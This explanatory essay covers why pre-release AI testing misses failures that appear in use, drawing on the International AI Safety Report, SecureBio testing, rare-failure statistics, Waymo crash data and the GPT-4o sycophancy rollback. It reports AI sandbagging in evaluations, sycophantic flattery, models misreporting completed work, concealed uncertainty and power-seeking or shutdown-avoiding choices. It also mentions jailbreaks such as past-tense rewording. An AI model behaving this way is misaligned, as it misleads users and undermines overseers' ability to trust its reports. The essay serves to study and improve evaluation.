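# The gap between testing AI before release and its failures in use, and what it means for regulators and insurers

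## What tests before release show, and the two problems they leave

Pre-deployment evaluation tests an AI model's abilities or behaviour before release. AI companies run many of these tests, outside specialists run others, and companies and governments rely partly on the results when making release decisions. The tests catch real faults but miss failures that appear only once people use the product. Evidence about those failures builds up slowly, while developers release new models every few months. Regulators and insurers therefore have to make decisions about AI with incomplete information.

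The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the two problems the evaluation gap and the evidence dilemma. The series goes back to the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, where the governments present asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI and its risks. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired this second edition, published in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel. The report reviews existing research and recommends no policies. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and newer models have made many of its statements about what AI can and cannot do out of date, but its account of testing depends much less on which model is current.

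### A model and the system around it

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can do many kinds of task, such as summarising a document, writing code or answering questions about chemistry. It learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by programmers. In pre-training, developers run huge amounts of text, images or audio through a neural network (layers of simple connected units), and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. In post-training, developers refine the model by training it on chosen examples, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't.

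Training an AI model produces billions or trillions of numbers that nobody can read the way an engineer reads ordinary code. Developers find out what a new model does mostly by running it, which is why testing matters so much. In mature safety-critical industries, systems often have to meet a numerical threshold for reliability. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer scientists cannot yet give a robust numerical estimate of an AI system's reliability.

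People use AI systems, which combine one or more models with other components. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A company that builds on a model typically adds standing instructions (what tone to take, which topics to avoid), tools such as a search engine or a customer database, and filters that block harmful requests or answers. Extra software, known as scaffolding, can let the model plan and act over many steps, and people then call the system an agent. Users also affect the results through what they ask and what they do with the answers. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) argues that a failure may start in the data or in the way the parts fit together, so testing the model alone covers only some of what can go wrong.

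A developer can also release one model in more than one system. Anthropic, for example, released a new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, does not have those safeguards. Whether the model will help with a risky task therefore depends on which configuration a person is using.

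SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much this can matter. SecureBio, an independent organisation that tests models for biological misuse, received several variants of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra that had the same underlying model but different safeguards. In one test, it asked them for help evading the screening that commercial suppliers of synthetic DNA apply to orders. The variants with full production safeguards refused every request. An early variant with the outer filters switched off refused only 2.1% of them, although earlier pre-release models in that condition had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters. A tester with access only to the finished product would have seen every request refused both before and after the fix. The weakness was still worth fixing,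 since attackers may get past the filters and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers.

### What testers do before release

The simplest kind of test is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions on which the human expert baseline is 21.6%. Benchmarks are easy to repeat and can be used to compare models.

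Tests for dangerous capabilities look for skills that could do serious harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate assessments for biology and chemistry, for cybersecurity, and for AI self-improvement. (A system card describes a model and how its developer tested it.) Some of these tests go beyond questions and answers and give the model tools and a long task. In an uplift study, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model.

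In red-teaming, testers act as adversaries and try to provoke failures, for instance by looking for "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to break its own safety restrictions. Unlike a fixed benchmark, a red team can adapt its attacks to the system it is testing. But its findings depend on who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and what tools the model can use, and Bengio and colleagues warn that a clean result does not mean the risk is low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests for jailbreaks, false statements, deception of users and disobeyed restrictions, along with further evaluations by outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

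Developers may also let a limited group of real users try a model before general release. Anthropic says customers with early access ran their own tests on Claude Fable 5. It withheld an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because of the jump in its capabilities, and gave it only to selected partners in a defensive cybersecurity programme. The findings were to inform later releases. Such trials test a model on real work, but hand-picked partners don't represent the public well and have little reason to attack the product.

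Outside testers can have little time to test a model before its release. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later. It received updated launch candidates on 6 November and delivered its final report a week later, on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

Testers use all these methods to measure either capabilities, which are what a model can do, or propensities, which are what it tends to do unprompted or in ordinary use. Answering expert virology questions is a capability, while agreeing with a user's mistaken opinion instead of correcting it, which researchers call sycophancy, is a propensity. To measure a capability, testers try as hard as they can to elicit it, because clear successes show that the model has it. SecureBio's virology scores therefore exclude questions that the model refused. Failing to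 find a capability is much weaker evidence than finding one, since a different prompt or more computing power at the time of use may bring it out. To measure a propensity, testers need realistic conditions and a count of how often the behaviour occurs.

### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues define the evaluation gap as the failure of tests before release to reliably predict how useful or risky an AI system will be in the real world. The tests can err in either direction. In one study they cite, an AI agent wrote code that worked but still needed a lot of human repair before a real project could use it, so the test overstated the agent's usefulness. Regulators and insurers have more to fear from tests that understate danger. Bengio and colleagues give three reasons for the gap.

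Some tests mismeasure the skill they are meant to measure. A model may reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, without the skill in question, or it may have memorised the answers because the benchmark's questions were in its training data. Scores can also be too low. In experiments, models have sometimes performed below their real ability during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. These flaws distort some scores more than others. SecureBio ran GPT-6.2 Astra on both the original virology test and a newer version that is harder to pass by shortcuts, and the model scored about 61% on each. That suggests shortcuts contributed little to the original score, though the two versions may differ in other ways.

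Even a sound test score may not predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. This is good evidence that standard scores can hold steady while behaviour gets worse. It is weaker evidence that the errors could not have been found before release, because the researchers found them with other tests. A second study examined more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting and found clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results. Without a rate, we can't tell how common such answers are.

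The remaining reason is that testers cannot test for a failure they have not thought of. A general-purpose model has too many possible uses for anyone to list, and small changes can matter: researchers got past safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. The world also moves after release. Vadlamani and colleagues note that users change their behaviour in response to a system and find new uses for it, and they point to Tay, the Microsoft chatbot of 2016, which users steered into posting abuse. (Failures that testers do anticipate can still escape them by being rare, which is a question of statistics.)

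### What the gap is not

Some bad outcomes after release are not part of the evaluation gap. Suppose a furniture shop puts a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant runs on a general-purpose model, with instructions that set out the returns policy, a tool for looking up orders and a filter for abusive language. Before launch, the shop's testers ask it 500 questions about the policy, and it answers 495 correctly.

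A month later a customer asks about two orders in one message. The assistant applies the sofa's return terms to made-to-measure curtains and promises a refund that the shop does not owe. This is an example of the evaluation gap, because nobody anticipated the failure and none of the 500 test questions involved two orders. Another example would be if the assistant gave way to customers who shouted or pleaded, after being tested only on calm questions. If the test was multiple-choice and the longest answer was usually right, the 99% score did not measure knowledge of the policy.

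If the shop tries two newer models and both also score 99%, the benchmark has become too easy, or "saturated", and the shop can no longer use it to tell which model is better. Nothing has gone wrong in use, though, and the score may still accurately predict how the assistant handles ordinary policy questions. Harder questions would let the shop compare the models again, but they would not necessarily narrow the evaluation gap, because a harder benchmark can be just as different from what customers ask.

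The testers also noticed that the assistant misquotes delivery dates for overseas orders about one time in fifty. The manager launched it anyway, with a note asking customers to check. When a customer gets a wrong date, the failure results from the manager's decision to accept an error that testing had found. If the true rate turns out to be one in five, the errors beyond one in fifty belong to the evaluation gap. Real developers make such decisions with far more at stake. In 2025 several of them released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues find no established mechanism for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

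Last, a fraudster types in a trick message and gets a staff discount code. If the testers had reported that this trick sometimes beats the filter, the loss is deliberate misuse that the shop knew its safeguards would not reliably stop. If no tester had foreseen the trick, the loss belongs to the evaluation gap, even though the user still meant harm. Because the distinction depends on what the testers knew before launch, an outsider who wants to sort real failures this way needs the developer's test records as well as a list of failures, and developers keep much of that information private.

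### The evidence dilemma

Because tests before release don't predict behaviour in use well (the evaluation gap), some of the best evidence comes from use and takes time to collect. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Acting early on thin evidence may entrench rules that don't work or that do damage, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. People disagree about how to weigh these dangers. Bengio and colleagues write about policymakers, but an insurer who has to price a policy this year is in much the same position.

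The dilemma is harder because the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Better tests would help, but probably only up to a point, since some effects, such as weaker critical thinking among people who rely on AI tools, may take years of use to appear.

Developers revise their judgements as evidence comes in. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting against human intentions) from "very low" to "low". It said it did so because it was less certain after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Scientific reviewers also struggle to keep up. After the first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl concluded that one report a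 year was not enough and began to publish updates between editions (*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*).

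## Why rare failures escape even large tests

A developer who tests a model on thousands of conversations and sees no failures often learns only a little about how common failures can be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test with no failures.

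### The rule of three

Call the true failure rate p, and suppose a tester runs n conversations. Each one goes well with probability 1 − p. If the conversations are independent, all of them go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester wants the largest p that would still produce a clean run reasonably often, and by convention that means 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

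p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials show no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n. If the tester sees one failure, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n.

The "95%" means that if the true rate were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than one in twenty. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

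Testing 100,000 conversations without seeing a failure rules out only failure rates above roughly 0.003%. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested OpenAI models on about that many conversations. They note that a failure with a true rate of roughly 0.003% has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size.

A test of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. In a service with a billion conversations a day, that failure would occur about a hundred times daily. Testers would need 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of catching it at least once, and the service handles that many in about 43 minutes.

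| Clean tests | Highest failure rate they leave open | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 100 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the real numbers may be far lower or zero. How much they matter depends on the type of failure. A service could tolerate a hundred misquoted delivery dates a day, but a single successful attempt at the worst kinds of misuse could be catastrophic.

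### Where the assumptions break

The derivation assumes that the trials are independent and that they have the same mix of users, requests and circumstances as real use. Real tests seldom fully meet either condition.

Test prompts are not independent when testers create many of them by rewording a few. Suppose a set of 100,000 prompts consists of 1,000 basic requests with 100 rewordings of each. If the model either fails on every rewording of a request or on none, the test amounts to only 1,000 independent trials, and the bound is 0.3% instead of 0.003%. In practice, wording makes some difference, so the bound is between these two figures.

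Failures in use can also happen together, because every copy of a model has the same weaknesses. An average failure rate, even a correct one, doesn't show this risk. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak, thousands of people can try it the same evening. Similarly, in April 2026 the cars of Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, appeared to shut down all at once across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*.

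Making tests match real use is even harder. Sheahan and Carroll used conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. In a form of deployment simulation, they had recent OpenAI models write new final replies and compared the failure rates with those in real ChatGPT traffic. This worked well given the age of the chats, with 95% of the predictions within a factor of about eleven of the real rate. But for six kinds of failure involving agents and tools, such as misreporting what work the model had completed, the prediction errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest. The old chats contained few of the long tasks in which those failures occur.

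A trial with real users brings the test inputs closer to real use, but as Jones and colleagues note, it can't account for changes over time. Attackers, for instance, adjust to what the model refuses, so their success rate depends partly on how hard they try.

The rule also accounts only for failures that testers notice. If the grader, which is often another AI model, misses half the failures, a clean result puts the upper bound on the true rate at 6/n instead of 3/n. Sheahan and Carroll repeated their analysis without showing the grader the models' internal reasoning. Average accuracy fell only a little, but the prediction error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, in which a model hides how unsure it is.

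### The miles a self-driving car would need

Kalra and Paddock made the classic calculation of this kind in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the American research organisation RAND on how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles of driving in 2013. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. By the time of the report, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles with no deaths. By the same rule, its death rate could still have been as high as about 230 per 100 million miles, over 200 times the human figure.

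The 275 million miles is a minimum that applies only if the fleet kills no one. If deaths do occur, measuring their rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were truly 20% safer than human drivers, a study would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. If they were only 5% safer, it would need 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they require less driving: 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate for reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not demonstrate safety with respect to deaths and injuries before release, and that some uncertainty would remain whatever other methods developers added.

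Ten years later, one fleet, Waymo's, has almost reached 275 million miles. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers in the same areas, or about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault, and both differences are statistically significant.

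Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths alone, and it gives no separate figure for them. Serious crashes are very roughly twenty times as common as deaths, and a 95% reduction is much easier to detect than the 20% reduction in Kalra and Paddock's example, so it makes sense that Waymo can detect a difference in serious crashes but not yet in deaths.

The 275 million miles applies only to a fleet without a death. Understanding AI's review of 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment includes a fatal one from September 2025. A motorcyclist hit a Waymo from behind as it was pulling into a car park, fell in front of a second car and later died in hospital. This death counts even if the Waymo did nothing wrong, because the human death rate also includes deaths that were somebody else's fault. A single death raises the required distance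 to about 435 million miles, though this is a rough figure because a national death rate is not the right benchmark for city streets. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports another death, in Dallas in August 2026, after the period that Waymo's figures cover.

Independent researchers have checked part of Waymo's safety record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American road-safety organisation, describes its study of about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. In Austin, where the sample was small, their crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The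 study gives no rates for Waymo's competitors, because they don't publish their mileage.

This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have, but almost none of it existed before the public could ride in them. Waymo uses simulation and other methods to decide whether new software is ready, then checks the crash record afterwards. The 271.3 million miles also combine many versions of the software, because splitting them up would leave too few miles per version for firm conclusions. Strictly, the count restarts with each update unless there is separate reason to think the new version is no worse. AI developers face the same problem because they replace their models every few months.

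The comparison covers ordinary streets, not freeways, in cities that get little snow. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that conditions like these are part of the safety claim, and that extending the claim to other conditions requires more evidence.

A good average can also hide a specific fault. In November 2026 the American road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into whether a Waymo software fix had worked, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The fix was supposed to stop the cars from driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for finishing the installation. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so this fault would not have shown up in the injury statistics.

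### Testing the risky cases more heavily

Testers can find rare failures with fewer trials if they know roughly where to look. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 concerns medicine doses for children, and a model gives a dangerous answer in one in 10,000 of those and never anywhere else. Its overall failure rate is then one in ten million. A random sample of a million conversations would include about 1,000 on children's doses and would probably contain no failure. If testers instead draw 100,000 conversations from that topic alone, they can expect about ten failures, while random sampling would need about 100 million conversations to produce as many. They can then estimate the overall failure rate by multiplying the rate they observe within the topic by the topic's share of real use.

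Statisticians call the general method importance sampling. Each test result is weighted by how often that kind of case occurs in real use divided by how often it occurs in the test. The weighted average failure rate then estimates the failure rate in real use.

The estimate depends on the weights being right. If conversations about children's doses are really one in 100 rather than one in 1,000, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The other 99.9% of conversations are a bigger problem. In the example the model never fails there, but the testers don't know that. Suppose they run another 100,000 tests on ordinary conversations and find no failures. By the rule of three, the failure rate there could still be as high as 0.003%, which is 300 times the rate they estimated for the risky topic. Heavy sampling of known dangers measures those dangers well, but it cannot put a tight limit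 on the total failure rate unless the testers have another reason to trust the model on everything else.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use the most dangerous queries in a test set to estimate how dangerous the worst queries in a larger set would be. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query that gets a refusal on the first try may get harmful instructions on the thousandth. Jones and colleagues call the share of answers that show the bad behaviour the query's *elicitation probability*. Elicitation probabilities distinguish a query that nearly got a harmful answer from one that never would, while a pass-or-fail test records the same result for both.

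The worst query in 1,000 is usually more likely to cause a failure than the worst in 100, and Jones and colleagues found that this likelihood tends to rise in a regular pattern as the number of queries grows. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst query in 100 causes a failure once in 10⁸ tries and the worst in 1,000 does so once in 10⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If it shrinks by another quarter with every tenfold increase in queries, it will be 4.5 at 10,000 queries and about 3.4 at 100,000. The worst query would then cause a failure about once in 2,400 tries, compared with once in a million for the worst query in the original test of 1,000.

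Jones and colleagues convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to study events such as record floods, gives three possible shapes for the far end of a wide range of distributions. They assume the Gumbel shape, under which the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a nearly straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to higher scores.

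The researchers checked their forecasts by having a model generate 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they predicted the elicitation probability of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They tested versions of Claude from 2024. The forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

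A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries rather than only the worst ones, did worse. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers false confidence.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across a whole deployment. That chance can be high even when any single query is unlikely to produce one. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 63%.

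In a separate experiment, the researchers varied the standing instructions given to a model and asked it multiple-choice questions in which some answers involved seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice under any set of instructions. The average error was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it rose to 0.14 in the cases that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made the bad answer more likely than the alternative. A model's choice on a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

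These forecasts are useful given how little a plain pass-or-fail test would have revealed, but it is much less clear that they would hold for a real service. The experiments extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion conversations takes six. Jones and colleagues expect the line to hold further out, but checking that would require millions to billions of queries. A line through ten points also depends a good deal on which queries were sampled. And the test queries always came from the same source as the queries they represented, so the experiments left out the mismatch with real use that Sheahan and Carroll found for agents.

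### Provoking failures on purpose

Testers can also search for failures directly, for instance with a program that keeps changing a prompt until the model misbehaves. This can find in an afternoon a failure that random sampling would miss in a million conversations, but it doesn't show how often the failure would occur in use. If 40 of a red team's 10,000 attempts succeed, the 0.4% success rate applies only to those attempts. Users may write something similar every day or never. Weighted sampling avoids this problem because testers know, at least roughly, how common each kind of conversation is, whereas nobody knows how often users would write a string of odd characters that a search program found.

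Jones and colleagues point out that such a search may find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and may miss common ones by changing the wrong part of the input or stopping too early. They suggest using searches and forecasts together, since the two depend on different assumptions. For security, though, a failure can be worth fixing however rare it is, because an attacker needs only one prompt that works and can share it.

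Weighted sampling and extrapolation also need test inputs that include the kind of situation in which the system fails. If testers never sampled a certain kind of conversation, they have no results from it to weight. The Gumbel line applies only to queries like those in the test set and to the one behaviour that the graders looked for. Testers could not use a million questions about chemicals to forecast how often an agent will delete the wrong files on the third day of a task.

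Understanding AI reports that in October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. The car could not continue and stopped in the right-hand lane. Just over two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's miles on ordinary streets, however many, could not have shown how often this failure would happen.

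## Tests that do not match how people use a model

A test large enough to catch rare failures can still mislead a developer, because the test conversations differ from the ones users have. This is a problem of validity, which is whether a test result supports the conclusion people draw from it.

A valid test measures what it is meant to measure (construct validity), and its results carry over to the people and settings in which the model will be used (external validity). Suppose a chatbot gets 95% on a medical licensing exam. If it has memorised the questions, the test lacks construct validity because the score does not measure medical knowledge. If the chatbot has the knowledge but patients forget to mention the symptom that matters, the score measures medical knowledge well but poorly predicts how well the chatbot will advise them, so the test lacks external validity.

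Both problems seem to be common. In a University of Oxford news release (2026), Adam Mahdi of the Oxford Internet Institute said that many evaluations fail at the first step. *How to catch AI privacy violations in data pipelines and agent workflows* (Kota, 2026) cites surveys by the trade publication VentureBeat of businesses that test AI features before release. Roughly 42% to 52% of these businesses had shipped a feature in the past year that passed its tests and later failed. That figure covers every kind of failure the tests missed, including those that were merely rare.

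### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of the checks the update had passed. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

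In training such an update, OpenAI rewards the model's answers according to several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. This update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, so rewarding their approval probably made the model more agreeable.

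OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before release. Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety tests mainly checked for direct harm by malicious users and for bad answers to high-stakes questions about topics such as suicide and health. Experts inside the company talked to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, whose ratings, preferences and usage suggested that they liked it.

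The expert testers were less sure. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had explicitly told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No release test tracked sycophancy either. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for a while, its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to the unease of a few testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

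The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, puts the episode at about three and a half days. That is quick, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

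The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and OpenAI took this as a sign that the answers were good for them. That inference is invalid for a sycophantic model, because people may like its answers even when they are harmful. OpenAI had also used the same kind of feedback as a training reward, and counting thumbs-up ratings is a poor way to catch a model that has been trained to get them. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. For example, people had already begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year before.

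Some testers had noticed that something was wrong, so part of this failure was a release decision rather than an evaluation gap. Lambert is fairly sympathetic, because a developer checks something like hundreds of signals before a release and can easily believe that they cover everything. He sees a harder problem in ChatGPT's ability to remember facts about each user, which OpenAI found made the sycophancy worse in some cases. To test for that, a developer would have to invent users who span the whole range of normal use, which Lambert considers almost impossible.

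OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase for users who want to give direct feedback.

### Training a model to sound warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, produced a similar fault on purpose. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and chatbots, rewrote the chatbots' replies in a warmer style with the same content, and trained five 2024 models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o, on the result. They then compared each warm model with its original on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

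They summarise the increase in errors as 10 to 30 percentage points, a figure Bengio and colleagues repeat. The average increase was lower. On plain questions, warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 points, from original rates of 4% to 35%. The increase was 11 points when the user stated a false belief ("I think the answer is London"), and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. Sadness had the largest effect of any emotion. The 10-to-30-point range presumably describes the harder conditions and the worst-affected models.

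The warm models still scored about as well as the originals on two popular benchmarks of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge benchmark. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. To check that warmth, rather than retraining itself, caused the extra errors, Ibrahim and colleagues trained two of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style. Those models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.

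A developer could have found these errors before release, since they appeared on public question sets and adding a sad remark to a question takes one sentence. More worryingly, instructing a model to be warm also raised errors, though the increase was smaller and less consistent than with retraining. A business that builds on somebody else's model can write such an instruction long after the developer has finished testing.

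### Medical advice and the people who receive it

Medicine has some of the best evidence on whether test results carry over to real users, although most studies don't examine this. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) cites a review of 519 evaluations of language models, only 5% of which used data from real patient care. A second review, of 4,609 studies up to late 2025, found only 19 randomised trials that used real-world data.

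Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested whether chatbots help people decide what to do about symptoms. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions. The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS's. Participants listed the conditions they thought relevant and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

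When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

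Information got lost in both directions between users and models. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of all conversations. But they suggested about two conditions per conversation, only a third of their suggestions were right, and users were hardly better than chance at picking out the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, one was correctly sent to emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

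Bean and colleagues also checked whether common tests would have predicted these results. Exam questions about the same conditions would not have. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the scenario. Simulated patients, played by another language model, were also poor predictors. They named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios than people did. So a developer cannot fix the problem just by having one chatbot talk to another.

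The participants were not actually ill, and someone with a real headache may describe it better or worse than someone reading about one. The models are also old, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024. They expected newer models to score higher on benchmarks but thought it unclear whether real users would benefit.

Later studies suggest that newer models are much better at medical conversations. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), a neurosurgeon played the patient and the model played a doctor with a limited number of questions. Performance rose steadily, particularly among models tested in 2026, and the two best models met safety thresholds that the researchers had set in advance. But a neurosurgeon makes an unusually good patient, because a specialist knows which details matter. Google Research's *SymptomAI* used real participants and compared the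 system's diagnoses with those of clinicians and with readings from the participants' Fitbits. That comparison tests whether the system reaches the right diagnosis, but not what people do with it, and Bean's participants often went wrong after the model had mentioned the right diagnosis.

Even results from real clinics need careful reading. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* reports that an autonomous primary-care system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters. That figure covers only cases where the system's confidence cleared a set threshold. In the cases the researchers excluded, the diagnoses matched 87.0% of the time.

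Users' approval can mislead in medicine, as it did with GPT-4o. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study by Abaluck and colleagues in which a language model helped health workers decide which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers preferred the notes written with the model's help, and the model led them to rethink their decisions, but they became no better at sending the right patients for tests. *Deployment-Centered Evaluation* (2026) followed a system built into medical-records software through four and a half months of live use. It measured success by whether clinicians accepted the system's answers, so its results call for the same caution.

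### The study of 300,000 medical calls

The 300,000 medical interactions that Bengio and colleagues cite were real calls made by clinicians rather than patients. *Real-World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)* reports that 6,234 American nurses and doctors evaluated over 307,000 calls with an AI agent that handles patient education, follow-ups and administrative support, and does not diagnose. Hippocratic AI, which makes the agent, says it hired these clinicians to make test calls, and it separately counts 1.85 million calls with patients.

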